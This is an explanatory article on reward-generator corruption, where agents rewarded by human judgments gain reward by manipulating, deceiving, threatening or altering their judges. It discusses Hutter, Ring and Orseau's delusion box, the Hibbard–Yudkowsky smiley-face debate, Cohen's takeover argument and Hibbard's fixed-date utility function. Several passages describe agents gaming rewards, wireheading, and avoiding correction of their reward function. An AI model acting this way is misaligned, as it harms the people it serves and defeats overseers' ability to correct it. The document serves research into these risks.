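# Reward-Generator Corruption: Why Agents Rewarded for Human Value Judgments Have a Reason to Change the Humans

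## Human judgments as rewards: the terms and the basic problem

Reward-generator corruption is a failure that can arise when an artificial agent gets its reward from people's judgments. The reward generator is whatever produces the agent's reward, which in this setting is people. The designers mean the agent to earn reward by improving whatever those people are judging, but it can sometimes earn as much or more by changing, deceiving or pressuring them. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, used the term in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) and returned to the problem in *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption* (2015).

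Much of the early work on the problem is mathematical. Researchers define an agent by an equation and then ask what the equation would make the agent do, which lets them study machines that nobody can yet build. The work uses few terms, and most have plain meanings.

### Agents, histories and utility

At each discrete time step, the agent takes an action (a motor command, a spoken sentence) and receives an observation (a camera image, a reply). The environment is everything that receives the actions and produces the observations. The interaction history, written h, is the sequence of actions and observations up to a given step, and it is the only information the agent can use to choose its next action.

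The agent learns an environment model from its history. This model is a program that predicts the probability of each possible next observation for each action the agent might take. In Hibbard's 2015 paper, the agent adopts the single program that best explains its history. Each program's score combines the probability it gives the past observations with a starting weight, which halves with each extra bit of program length. His toy example is a program that produces the observation 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2, whatever the agent does. It gives the observations 1, 0, 1 a probability of 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.128. A model of a real household would be much larger and would have to include the people who live there, since they cause much of what the agent observes.

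A utility function is a rule that gives each history a number, which the agent tries to make large. For a reinforcement-learning agent the number is simply a reward that arrives from outside as part of the observation. Because actions have delayed effects, the agent also needs a way to trade utility now against utility later. Discounting does this with a factor γ between 0 and 1: utility one step ahead counts γ times its face value, utility two steps ahead γ² times, and so on, giving a total of

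u₀ + γu₁ + γ²u₂ + …

The agent estimates this total for each available action, averaging over the observations its model predicts and assuming that it will choose the best action at each later step. It then takes the action with the highest estimate. Hibbard compares the calculation to a giant game of chess, in which the environment's responses take the place of the opponent's moves.

A self-modifying agent can change its own program or goals. Any agent that runs on a real computer could in principle become one, because the computer is part of the world the agent acts in. Hibbard wants to allow some self-modification. An agent should be able to recognize that more computing power would raise its future utility, so its possible actions have to include self-improvements. But if the agent can rewrite the part of itself that decides what counts as good, it can also act to stop its designers from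 rewriting that part.

### Hutter's remark about teachers

Marcus Hutter stated the problem in his 2005 book on universal artificial intelligence, a theory he developed. The theory centers on AIXI, an ideal agent that considers every computable environment consistent with its history, gives simpler environments more weight, and maximizes its expected total reward. No computer can run AIXI exactly, but it shows what reward maximization would look like without practical limits.

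The passage also appears in Hutter's earlier report *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003). He wrote that sufficiently intelligent agents may increase their rewards by "psychologically manipulating their human 'teachers', or by ..." He called this a general sociological problem that successful AI would cause, not one specific to AIXI.

In the formal framework, a teacher who hears the agent speak and answers with a reward is part of the environment, so a good environment model has to predict her. If the model can predict how she responds to a clean floor, it can also come to predict how she responds to flattery, a false report or a threat. The agent compares all its actions by expected total reward, regardless of how each reward comes about, so it judges manipulating the teacher by the same standard as cleaning the floor.

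This gives the agent an incentive only if two conditions hold. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) defines an instrumental goal as an event that the agent can bring about and that raises the reward it observes. An agent that cannot influence its teacher fails the first condition, and one that already gets the maximum reward in every state fails the second. Hutter treated the first as settled for advanced systems, writing that every intelligence superior to humans is capable of manipulating them. That is plausible, but he offered no argument for it, and it does not establish how much skill a particular system would need to manipulate a particular person.

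Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, returned to the matter with a humanoid robot that has AIXI as its brain and is rewarded partly by teachers and partly according to its own battery level and physical condition. He listed what such a robot might do if released into society. He answered "likely yes" to self-improvement and "likely no" to hacking its own reward system, because a robot that drugs itself would soon die and lose its future reward. He also listed manipulating or threatening the teacher, but gave no verdict on it, and he described many of these questions as essentially unexplored.

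His reason against self-drugging doesn't apply to the teacher, because a robot that keeps its teacher compliant need not neglect its battery. The teacher may well keep the battery charged.

### A bad rule, a false picture, an altered judge

Writers on AI often use "wireheading" for several different failures. The word goes back to a 1954 experiment in which James Olds and Peter Milner ran wires into the reward centers of rats' brains, and the rats pressed a lever to receive current rather than eat. Hibbard notes that people apply the word both to an agent that fools itself and to an agent that alters its judges. These two failures should be distinguished from each other and from mistakes in the reward rule, because fixing one may not fix the others.

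A reward rule can be mistaken even when everything else works correctly. Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, mention a robot whose designers reward it for moving forward and avoiding obstacles, hoping that it will explore. The robot soon finds that driving in circles also satisfies the rule. Its sensors are accurate and nobody has interfered with the reward, so the designers only need a better rule.

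Self-delusion means raising reward by falsifying the agent's own observations or reward signal without changing the judges. Ring and Orseau study it with an imaginary device, the delusion box, which sits between the world and the agent's sensors. The agent's action has two parts: an ordinary action on the world, and a small program that the box runs on each incoming observation. Initially, the program leaves observations unchanged. A reinforcement-learning agent can change the program so that it reports the maximum reward, 1, at every step.

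Ring and Orseau also calculate when the agent would start using the box. Let p be the probability that the agent assigns to there being such a box, and r the average reward it expects without using it. Using the box is worth at least p, and not using it is worth at most pr + (1 − p), so the agent will prefer the box by the time p exceeds 1/(2 − r). For example, an agent that expects an average reward of 0.7 without the box will use it by the time it is about 77 percent sure that the box exists. Agents that pursue a fixed goal defined on their observations, or that try to predict their observations correctly, also use the box. Of the four designs in the paper, only the knowledge-seeking agent does not keep using it, because it learns nothing new about the world from sham observations.

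Hutter had expected the need to survive to hold an agent back from giving itself maximum reward. But Ring and Orseau find that when the environment can rewrite the agent's code, the optimal reinforcement-learning agent, under some simplifying conditions, behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to keep its code intact. It gives itself the maximum reward and protects its ability to keep doing so. Their arguments are mostly informal and concern ideal agents, so they establish an incentive but give little indication of how soon a real system would act on it. Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, found a small version of this behavior in trained language models. When Llama-3.1-8B received its own grade as its reward, reward on a summarization task rose to about 0.95 while accuracy stayed near 0.05.

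An agent can corrupt the humans who judge it without falsifying the reward signal. A drawing in Hibbard's book shows a robot that is rewarded for work that helps a man, then performs brain surgery on him so that it gets the reward whether it helps or not. The robot's sensors work and the signal accurately reports the man's approval, but the surgery has changed what he approves of.

A cure for self-delusion can therefore fail here. Hibbard's answer to the delusion box was to compute utility from the agent's environment model instead of its raw observations, so that the agent would gain nothing by taping a picture over its camera. That helps when the picture is false and the model is accurate. But after the surgery the man really is satisfied, so even an accurate model gives the agent the utility it sought by altering him.

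Deception and threats fall somewhere between the two clear cases. An assistant that pushes the mess under the bed changes its owner's beliefs but not her values. An assistant that threatens her changes only the rating she is willing to give. Both count as reward-generator corruption because both act on the person who judges. She would still give a low rating if she knew the facts and could speak freely, whereas if the assistant had changed her values, even those conditions would not ensure a low rating.

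Everitt and colleagues instead distinguish tampering with the information that reaches the reward function from tampering with the function itself. They put interference with the human feedback that trains the function in the second category. They also mention Stuart Russell's hypothesis that social media algorithms influence their users' emotions to generate more "likes" as a possible case in present-day systems. But they assume throughout that the agent's actions cannot change the intended task. That assumption fails in the hardest cases of judge corruption, where the agent can change what the person intends.

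### The date of the judges

In a hypothetical example, a household assistant gets its reward from its owner, who rates results between 0 and 1. It can do the housework she wants, talk her into not minding the mess, or leave part of the housework undone and teach her something new, such as how to keep a garden.

| What the assistant does | Rating by the owner as she is now | Rating by the owner as she would be afterward |
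|---|---|---|
| Does the work she wants | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Makes her indifferent to the mess | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Teaches her something new | 0.5 | 0.9 |

The outcome time is when the state of affairs being judged (the tidy house, the dirty house, or the half-tidy house with a garden) occurs. The evaluation time is when the person holds the values used to judge it. Each row describes one outcome at one outcome time, and the columns differ only in evaluation time.

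If the later owner is the judge, the assistant scores highest by making her indifferent (1.0), next highest by teaching her (0.9), and lowest by doing what she asked (0.7). Compared with doing what she asked, making her indifferent scores 0.6 lower by her present values, but the change in her adds 0.9, for a net gain of 0.3. Teaching her scores 0.2 lower by her present values, but the change in her adds 0.4, for a net gain of 0.2.

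The problem gets worse as the assistant gives more weight to future rewards. Suppose that the ratings recur at every step, and that persuading her takes n steps during which the assistant earns nothing. It then gives up 0.7 per step for n steps in exchange for 1.0 per step afterwards, which increases its total discounted reward if γⁿ is greater than 0.7. With γ at 0.9, the assistant gains if persuasion takes at most three steps; with γ at 0.99, it gains even if persuasion takes thirty-five. Hibbard recommends a γ close to 1 so that an agent gives proper weight to people's evaluations of the long-term consequences of its actions. If later judges supply the ratings, a γ close to 1 also makes slow manipulation more rewarding.

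If the owner as she is now is the judge, the order reverses, with 0.7 for the work, 0.5 for the teaching and 0.1 for the indifference. The assistant gains nothing from her later contentment as such, because her later self is not the judge. Hibbard (2013) describes his own motives in this way in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*. He writes that he does not become a methamphetamine addict because he can foresee that the drug would stop him from valuing his health and the people close to him, and he values them now. His decision does not depend on whether he would be content as an addict. His three-argument utility function makes an agent separate the time of the values from the time of the outcome they judge.

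Judging outcomes by people's present values has a drawback, as the teaching row shows. The owner rates the gardening lesson below the housework because she doesn't yet care about gardens. She would be glad of the lesson afterward, but an assistant that answers only to her present values will keep cleaning. Over years, this becomes value lock-in, in which the agent keeps serving values that the people concerned have abandoned or would have abandoned.

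Present judges may also be mistaken. Everitt and colleagues describe a grid world in which the agent should gather diamonds but starts with a reward function that wrongly rewards rocks. The agent can visit a user, who corrects the function, or step on tiles that change it directly. An optimal agent that maximizes whatever reward it later observes makes the rewards for rocks and diamonds both positive and collects both. An agent that judges the future by its current function, and foresees how a correction would change its later actions, avoids the user and gathers rocks. Only a third agent, which uses its current function but plans as if its later actions would still follow that function, lets the user correct the function and gathers diamonds as intended.

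Hibbard's dilemma of 2015 is a choice between these problems, since an agent has a reason to change people if its values are updated to match theirs, but fixing the values at one date leaves them outdated. The household table shows a further difficulty, which is that the ratings don't distinguish manipulation from education. Most people would call the talk about the mess manipulation and the gardening lesson education, yet in both rows the owner rates the result below the housework now and above it afterward. The numbers differ in size, but size is a poor way to tell the two apart, because a good education can change a person far more than a little flattery does. They differ in how the change came about and whether she would have agreed to it beforehand, neither of which the ratings record.

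## A machine rewarded for human happiness: Hibbard's proposal of 2001

Hibbard proposed a design vulnerable to reward-generator corruption before he warned about the problem. In his magazine column *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) asked how to keep machines far more intelligent than people from harming humans. He rejected fixed laws like those Isaac Asimov wrote for his fictional robots, because laws are ambiguous and somebody has to interpret them. He preferred to build in a motive he called love for all humans, meaning that the machine should want people to be happy and prosper.

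In Hibbard's design, relatively simple machines first learn to recognize happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers then hard-wire what these machines learned into more complex machines as their reward, positive when people are happy and negative when they are unhappy. The complex machines also learn to predict future happiness, along with measures such as health and wealth, and use the predictions as values. The reward generator consists of the people and the happiness recognizer. The evaluation time always equals the outcome time, so the machine is rewarded for how people feel at that time, even if they have changed by then.

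Hibbard did warn against maximizing a single number such as average happiness, since that might reward a machine for causing the deaths of unhappy people. He also thought it risky for machines to want human company, and suggested rewarding them when people want their company, so that they would attract people rather than force themselves on anyone. But that would reward a machine for making people want its company by any means, including making them dependent on it. The column has no safeguard against a machine that changes people to make them happier.

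### The smiley-face objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, used the column as an example of technical failure in a chapter he drafted in 2006 for *Global Catastrophic Risks*. He asked whether a neural network trained to recognize smiling people would also accept a tiny picture of a smiley face. If a superintelligence were rewarded by such a network, he wrote, "would the galaxy end up tiled with tiny molecular pictures of smiley-faces?" Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, called the assumptions contradictory because they required a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too unintelligent to tell a smiley face from a human face.

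Hibbard and Yudkowsky argued the point in June 2006, in five public emails with the subject line *Re: Two draft papers*. In the first, Hibbard (2006) wrote that by the time people can build a superintelligence, they will also be able to build a recognizer more accurate than any human. Yudkowsky (2006) first replied that the problem is when the training happens. A young machine cannot make molecular smiley faces, so its trainers never mark one as wrong. Once it can make them, a vast number of tiny smiles will far outweigh people's frowns.

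In his second email, Yudkowsky distinguishes between telling two things apart and classifying them. Any program can tell a molecular smiley face from a human smile, because the two produce different data. But the data do not determine whether both belong in the class "smile." Suppose trainers label three human smiles as positive and a dozen dogs, cats, boats and cars as negative. A rule that accepts only human smiles fits every label, but so does a rule that also accepts molecular smiley faces.

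His later essay, *Magical Categories*, counts the ways to sort images into smiles and non-smiles. A black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible images and 2^(2^65,536) ways to sort them. The labels determine the sorting only for the images the trainers used, and the learner's own tendencies (its inductive bias) determine the rest. A bigger computer with the same tendencies would sort the images in the same way.

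In his last email, Hibbard replied that people broadly agree on classifications, well enough to understand each other. He argued that a sufficiently intelligent machine will learn that consensus if it is rewarded for agreeing with people while it learns to classify. The consensus is very clear that a molecular smiley face is not a human.

Hibbard's charge of contradiction fails against the 2001 design, which fixes the judgment of a relatively simple recognizer inside a much more intelligent machine. The machine could correctly identify the faces as fakes and still receive reward for them.

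The charge has more force against the design Hibbard had moved to by 2004, which he quoted in his first email. In that design, one set of learning processes keeps relearning what counts as a human and as human happiness, and is rewarded when the people it currently recognizes agree. Another set learns how to act, and is rewarded for happiness as the first set recognizes it. People could then reject molecular smiley faces the first time the machine made some, provided they were still able to object. Yudkowsky saw no relevant difference, since such a machine might also count tiny speakers chirping "Yes! Good job!" as human agreement.

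### What a better recognizer would cure

The emails are about false recognition, in which the recognizer accepts things that are not happy people. Near its end, *Magical Categories* describes a different problem, which arises even if the recognizer accepts exactly the human expressions that Hibbard would call smiles. While the machine was weak, it could produce smiles only by pleasing people, so it would seem to work correctly. With enough power, Yudkowsky wrote, it would "rip off your face, wire it into a permanent smile" and start making copies. The recognizer would be correct to accept this smile, because the machine has altered a real human face.

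A better recognizer, to the extent that one can be built, would prevent false recognition but do much less to prevent the machine from altering people. If it could distinguish a person's mood from her facial expression, it would give no reward for a smile held in place by wires while she was miserable. To earn the reward, the machine would have to change her actual mood, perhaps with drugs or surgery, or by getting her to expect less from life, and even a perfect recognizer would reward the result. Hibbard's extra measures of health and wealth might rule out crude surgery, but a gentler alteration could leave both unchanged. Better recognition therefore gives the machine a reason to make deeper changes in the person. The 2004 design adds a second reason to change people, since the machine could also gain by getting them to agree with its definition of happiness.

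In his second email, Hibbard asked Yudkowsky to attack a stronger version of the idea and listed what it should include. The machine would count each dead person as maximally unhappy, so it would gain nothing by killing the unhappy. It would combine people's happiness in a way that gave it no reason to increase or reduce the number of people. It would also give unhappiness more weight than happiness, so that it concentrated on people who needed help. None of this stops the machine from altering people. The extra weight on unhappiness may make things worse, because altering the unhappiest people would earn the most reward.

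Hibbard withdrew the proposal in two steps, for different reasons. In the same email, he abandoned hard-wired recognition because he thought a machine should keep learning to recognize people as they evolve. But he still held that "collective long-term human happiness should be the basic reinforcement value." A week later, he added that he would intervene if someone wanted to build a superintelligence from the 2001 paper, though he saw no chance of that.

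Hibbard took the second step in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, where he wrote that the 2001 proposal was open to the kind of corruption Hutter had described and might cause agents to alter humans to increase their expressions of happiness. The same problem applies to the 2004 design, since relearning what happiness looks like doesn't stop a machine from altering people to produce it. Hibbard proposed to fix this by judging every future by the values people hold at one fixed date.

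### From incentive to behavior

A machine that could raise its reward by altering people won't necessarily try. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that a sufficiently advanced agent probably would interfere with the source of its reward. They consider an ideal agent that has to work out its goal from what it observes. When people send it a large reward to show that something about the world is satisfactory, it may conclude that the sending of the reward itself satisfied them, and no observation can refute that conclusion.

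The machine Hibbard proposed in 2001 would face the same ambiguity. Its reward might depend on people being happy, or only on the recognizer registering happiness. As long as only happy people trigger the recognizer, both hypotheses predict the same rewards. The machine can test which is right with an experiment, such as forcing a smile onto an unhappy face to see whether it gets the reward.

In a follow-up essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, Michael Cohen restates the paper's six assumptions and estimates how likely each is to fail. The middle column of the table below applies the assumptions to Hibbard's machine.

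| Assumption | For a machine rewarded for happiness | Where Cohen thinks it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| The agent forms hypotheses about its environment at least as well as a person | It considers that its reward may depend only on the recognizer | Almost nowhere |
| It understands the costs and benefits of learning and acts rationally on them | It runs the experiment if the expected gain exceeds the cost | Pessimistic agents, and agents that stay close to imitating people |
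| It has no large bias against the hypothesis that its goal is the physical reward signal | It does not dismiss that hypothesis without evidence | Agents confined to a toy world, such as a chess program |
| Experiments that separate the hypotheses are possible and cheap | One forced smile costs it little | Agents with short horizons, and agents that have stopped learning |
| If no theoretical argument could rule out an achievement, an agent with enough possible actions can probably manage it | Some course of action gives it control of the recognizer or of people | An agent sealed in a box with its operator while it works |
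| An advanced agent can beat a less capable one wherever winning is possible | People who try to stop it lose | Almost nowhere |

Critics have mainly disputed the first assumption. They say that an advanced agent would not form hypotheses about where its reward comes from, because it would not be trying to maximize reward. Cohen accepts that an agent that simply tries to win at chess can collect reward at a superhuman rate without ever thinking about reward. But he asks his critics to imagine an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, fifty times each. To do well, it has to work out what produces reward in each game and then pursue it. He argues that an agent that found this strategy effective in the games would at least consider it elsewhere and find it effective there too.

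The critics answered that a person in that position starts with expectations about what counts as success and updates them for the game at hand. Cohen replied that if reward is the measure of success, this amounts to optimizing reward. The critics also pointed out that people do not devote their lives to maximizing dopamine. Cohen answered that people have innate drives that they did not learn from reward, so their behavior is a poor guide to how a pure reinforcement learner would behave.

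The video-game case shows that a broadly capable agent must sometimes track reward deliberately, but it is weaker evidence that the agent would do so in every other setting. The agent would find the strategy "effective" elsewhere only if it already measured success by reward there too, which the critics deny. Their objection is stronger against agents that were merely trained with rewards than against Hibbard's machine, which is designed to predict future happiness and use the predictions as its values.

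The same critics dispute the third assumption because they expect an agent to treat reward as evidence about the task and never as the goal. Cohen says they confuse the claim that an agent will consider the hypothesis its designers hope for, which is likely, with the claim that it will consider only that one, which is unlikely. An agent that ruled out reward as the goal without evidence would be dogmatic, and he expects dogmatism to make an agent less competent in general. He concedes the point for a program that has only ever seen chess boards, because a world that is just a chess board is far simpler to specify than a planet with a computer that simulates chess.

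The second and fourth assumptions depend on whether the machine can expect to gain more reward from the experiment than it loses. Suppose that Hibbard's machine receives 0.7 per step by making people happy, and assigns a 5 percent chance to forced smiles yielding 1.0 at every step from then on. Testing this takes one step and loses at most 0.7. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, an extra 0.3 at every later step is worth 0.3 × 0.99/0.01 = 29.7. Five percent of that is about 1.5, so the test is worth running. With γ at 0.9, the extra reward is worth only 2.7. Five percent of that is 0.135, so the test is not worth running.

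A short horizon therefore removes much of the incentive, as Cohen accepts, but he worries that many people and organizations will want agents that plan over the long term. Agents that stop learning after training cannot run the experiment at all, but he expects few developers to give up continual learning without a good reason.

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) describes an agent that would decline the experiment even with a long horizon. The agent gives each plan the lowest value that any of its plausible models assigns. Making people happy is worth 0.7 per step under either hypothesis. Forcing smiles is worth little if only happiness counts, so the agent has no reason to try it.

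This protection depends on the interference leaving people dissatisfied. In the paper's example, reward under the harmless model is the human operators' satisfaction, and the agent avoids seizing their keyboard because that would not satisfy them. An agent that could make the operators content with whatever it did might expect a high reward under both models.

Cohen quantified his doubts about the assumptions, and says he deliberately erred on the side of optimism. He gave a 40 percent chance that the second assumption fails for at least two-fifths of the extremely advanced agents that people run without trying to avoid the problem, and a 5 percent chance that the sixth fails for at least one in a hundred of them. These estimates are one researcher's judgments, written for a prize competition, and are not based on experiments.

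The last two assumptions extend the argument from attempted interference to catastrophe, because they imply that the agent succeeds and that nobody can stop it. Cohen claims this only for machines capable of taking over the world, and expects no such danger from merely human-level ones. Corrupting a single judge takes much less capability, since an assistant only has to be persuasive enough to overcome its owner's caution and talk her into not minding the mess.

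## Letting the people of one date judge every future

Hibbard addresses the problem of altered judges by having every possible future rated by people as they are at one date. *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors* (2012) first described the idea, and chapter 7 of *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* expanded it. The agent has to predict how people would rate futures they have never seen, so much of the design concerns getting those predictions safely.

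Hibbard thought a machine should learn human values from large samples of behavior, as translation programs had learned languages better from real usage than from linguists' rules. He did not want people to write down their values as rules, and he cites a survey of psychology research by Muehlhauser and Helm, who concluded that people cannot do this accurately. In one experiment they describe, men chose between photographs of two women's faces, and the researchers sometimes secretly handed them the photograph they had turned down. Many of the men readily explained why they had picked it. Learning human values from behavior, however, takes a powerful AI, which is only safe if it already knows those values.

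### An observer and an actor

Hibbard tries to avoid this circularity by splitting the work between two agents. The observer, π_model, only learns a model of the environment. Once that model is good enough, the actor, π_act, takes over and acts in the world.

The observer needs a history that includes an agent's actions, or it would learn little about how people respond to an agent. Hibbard has a large number of surrogate agents do the acting, each of which talks with one person and never with the other surrogates. He argues that no surrogate could then build a model of society, so none could threaten people as a central AI might. The observer watches people interact with their surrogates, each other and the physical world for a period that the designers choose. It then reports the program that best explains this history, h_m.

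According to Proposition 7.1 of the book, the observer will report its model accurately and will take no unintended instrumental actions, such as seizing computers to improve its score. The observer scores programs only on how well they explain the history h_m, with a bonus for shorter programs. That history ends before the observer finishes its calculation, so nothing it does with the report can change the score. It also has no equations for predicting the effects of its report, so it would not work out how people will use the model even if h_m contained enough information to do so. Hibbard conceded in 2012 that the result may seem obvious, but thought it worth proving because unintended behavior can be subtle.

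The proposition shows that the observer has no motive to lie, but the observer's model could still be wrong. The proposition also doesn't cover the surrogates, which Hibbard assumes to be safe. A surrogate could flatter the one person it talks to without any model of society, and her values at the end of h_m will be used to judge every later future. The judges could therefore be corrupted before the actor starts, an objection Hibbard does not raise.

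### People who rate their own futures

The actor starts with the observer's model and the designers' list of the people alive at that time. Each person on the list must correspond to something in the model. Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, explains that designers must write the descriptions to match against the model before the agent has learned it, using for instance a name, an address and photographs, and that the agent fails if nothing in the model matches.

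In Hibbard's first attempt, equation 7.7, the actor runs the model forward to a possible future and talks to a modeled person there, much as a surrogate talked to the real one. It asks her to rate her recent experience from 0 to 1. The model is probabilistic, so she may answer differently on different runs, and the actor takes an average weighted by probability:

rating = Σ P(run) × answer / Σ P(run)

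Both sums include only the runs in which she answers within a time limit. Suppose she answers 0.8 with probability 0.6, answers 0.4 with probability 0.2, and otherwise gives no answer. Her rating is then (0.48 + 0.08)/0.8 = 0.7. Modeled parents or guardians answer for small children.

Asking modeled people to judge futures has two advantages over a written list of values. They can react to a huge number of particular futures, including ones nobody thought of when the agent was built. The designers also don't have to understand how the model represents a person, because the actor only has to question the modeled person.

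The person who rates a modeled future is the person that future has produced. Hibbard writes the rating as u_d(z′)(h_d(z′)), where d is the person and z′ is the modeled future. The future appears twice because it supplies both her experiences and the values she judges them by. The actor can raise the rating by changing either, which is why the household assistant makes its owner indifferent to the mess.

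### Moving the judge back to the starting date

Hibbard's repair replaces the values of the future person with those of the same person at the end of h_m. This is harder to compute, because the earlier person has no recent experience of that future to rate. Hibbard connects two copies of the model, one that runs the future and one that contains the earlier person. The actor turns what it observes in the future copy into sights and sounds for her and treats her responses as controls, so she can look around as if in a virtual world. She explores a short interval at the end of that future and then gives her rating.

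The result is the three-argument utility function, u(h_m, h_x, h):

- h_m is the history from which the agent learns its model of the world and the people in it.
- h_x is the history that fixes who judges. The judges are the people as the model predicts them at its end.
- h is the history they judge, usually a possible future.

In the first attempt, the judges come from the future they are judging, so h_x = h. Hibbard fixes this by setting h_x = h_m, so that the people of one date judge every future. He keeps h_x as a separate variable because a later design varies it.

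Everything the actor does comes after h_m, so it can't change the people who judge. If the household assistant persuades its owner to love mess, her new opinion is part of h, and her earlier self can dislike it. The new opinion doesn't determine the rating, so the assistant does the housework.

The grid-world agents that judge the future by their current reward function take the same approach, which Everitt and colleagues call current-RF optimization and trace to Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2007 work on programs that can rewrite themselves. Their analysis assumes, among other things, that the reward function is private to the agent, meaning that it cannot directly affect the rest of the world.

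A reward function stored in a computer might meet that condition, but human values do not, because people act on them. Fixing the date of the judges therefore removes the gain from changing how people rate the world, but not the gain from changing what they do in it, an objection that Hibbard's chapter does not discuss. Suppose the owner is likely to take up gardening on her own and leave part of the housework undone. If her present self rates that future 0.5 and a clean house 0.7, the assistant has a reason to keep her from becoming interested in gardens. The grid-world agent that avoids the user does so to preserve its reward function, whereas this assistant would be preventing a person from changing.

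Her present self might object to being managed this way and rate that future low, which would remove the incentive. Hibbard (2019), in *"Human Compatible" and "Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors"*, leaves open the "interesting question" of how current humans would value futures in which their values are changed. The answer matters because, under this rule, the present judges' dislike of being changed is the main protection against it. The judges also have to notice the change, and each tour covers only a short interval, so a judge may see a contented woman in a tidy house without seeing how she became content.

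### Combining the ratings

Hibbard's actor serves everyone on the list, unlike the household example, which has one judge. He begins with a plain average of their ratings. He admits that there is no rigorous basis for adding up different people's values, but an agent that used only one person's values would make that person a dictator. Limiting every rating to the range from 0 to 1 gives each person the same maximum influence, which he compares to "one person, one vote." Someone who rates every future the same has no influence on the choice.

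The average rating can be high even when a few people are very unhappy. Hibbard considers using only the lowest rating, following the philosopher John Rawls, who held that inequalities should benefit the people who are worst off. He rejects this as politically unrealistic, since no society helps only its least contented member. It also fails if one person is dissatisfied whatever happens, because no action could then raise the score. As a compromise, he passes each rating through a function f that rises steeply at first and then more slowly, and averages the results.

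Hibbard does not choose a particular f, but f(x) = (3x − x²)/2 would meet his conditions. With this f, raising someone's rating from 0.1 to 0.2 adds 0.135 to that person's term in the average, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 0.065. The actor gains about twice as much by helping the unhappier person. In 2019, Hibbard called this weighting "a hack" and said that there seemed to be no good theoretical answers.

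The list of judges has to stay fixed for much the same reason as their values. If ten people each rate the future 0.5, the average is 0.5. If the actor could create ten more people who rate everything 1 and add them, the average would rise to 0.75 without benefiting the original ten. Under Hibbard's rule, people who appear later do not rate the future, so the actor cannot raise its score by creating them.

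Removing people from the list would be worse. Suppose three people rate a future 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, for an average of 0.6. If the agent dropped anyone who died, the third person's death would raise the average to 0.85. Hibbard keeps the dead on the list and gives them a rating of 0, so the average falls to about 0.57.

This zero applies to people who are dead at the date of the judges, h_x. When h_x = h_m, everyone on the list is alive at that date, including anyone who dies in the future being judged. Such a person tours a world in which she is dead and rates it by her present values. The protection for her life then comes from her own wish to go on living, as the model predicts it, and from other people's wish that she should. The zero matters when the judges come from a later date, by which some of them may have died.

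### Old values

Hibbard himself raised the strongest objection to a fixed date. People's values will evolve, he wrote, and they would regard it as a catastrophe if AI systems ran the world to serve their old values. "Would we want our current world run according to human prejudices of past ..." he asked. An agent built on this rule in 1700 would still consult its models of people from 1700. People born since then would have no ratings of their own, and their interests would count only as far as the people of 1700 cared about them.

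The rule fixes the standard of judgment but still allows the world to change, including the people in it. Hibbard expects people to want to become richer, more intelligent and better educated, so they can give high ratings to futures in which they have changed. If the owner valued learning for its own sake, she might rate the gardening lesson 0.8 instead of 0.5, and the assistant would teach her. But she can approve only of changes she already sees as worthwhile. People who think a prejudice is correct will probably give a low rating to a future in which their descendants have abandoned it.

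Hibbard concluded that an evolving utility function is risky, but less risky than one that badly mismatches human values. He therefore had the agent redefine its utility function periodically.

### Judges on a guided tour

Hibbard also acknowledged that his judges visualize a future rather than live in it. A tour might show the owner that she will be healthy and well housed, but it would reveal much less about whether she will be bored. He argued that visualization can still reveal a good deal about a person's health, freedom and happiness, and that people in the aggregate will give low ratings to catastrophes they can see. In the 2012 paper he went further, arguing that every sane person gives human extinction almost the lowest possible value, so the agent's utility function will too, and no unintended instrumental action will cause extinction.

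That is a reasonable argument about extremes, if the model is accurate and the tour shows the catastrophe. It helps less with ordinary choices, where people often misjudge what they will like. *Can Your AI Twin Meet People for You?* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites a speed-dating study in which people's self-reports before the dates could not predict how much a particular pair would desire each other. A vivid preview might do better than those questionnaires, but the finding suggests that some reactions depend on details people can't judge in advance.

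A more vivid tour creates a different problem, which Hibbard does not discuss. His equation fixes the judge's values at the start of the tour, but she gives her rating at the end, and what she sees in between can change her mind. Suppose the assistant considers a future where the house is filthy and a screen on every wall plays an argument that tidiness is a waste of life. A simulation of today's owner tours this future, finds the argument convincing and rates the house 0.8. That is higher than the 0.7 for a clean house, so the assistant leaves the real house dirty and installs the screens.

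In this case the assistant has corrupted a simulated judge without changing the real owner's present values. It can do this without intending to, because it picks the highest-rated of many possible futures, which favors futures that happen to persuade visitors as well as futures that are good to live in. Designers could shorten the tours or remove speech and writing from them, but the judges would then know less about what they were rating and could miss more. For example, the mess that the assistant has pushed under the bed lowers the rating only if the simulated owner thinks to look there.

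Informing a judge is hard to distinguish from altering her. A tour that fully conveyed what it is like to be the future owner might also give the judge that owner's values, which the fixed date was meant to exclude.

### How well can a machine model a judge?

This depends on the model giving the ratings that real people would give. People could not check every future because there would be far too many. Hibbard thought that an AI of more than human ability could learn to predict people's ratings, just as long-married couples learn each other's tastes. The equations need more computing power than the universe can supply, so a real system would have to approximate them, for example by sampling possible futures.

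Language models now allow a modest test of the idea. Researchers build "digital twins" by giving a model extensive information about one real person and asking it to answer as that person would. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), a paper on building such twins from survey data, reports results from earlier twins based on interviews and surveys. These twins predicted people's survey answers 86 percent as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers two weeks later. For twins given only demographic facts, the figure was 74 percent. In economic games, where people make choices instead of reporting opinions, accuracy was only 66 percent of people's own consistency.

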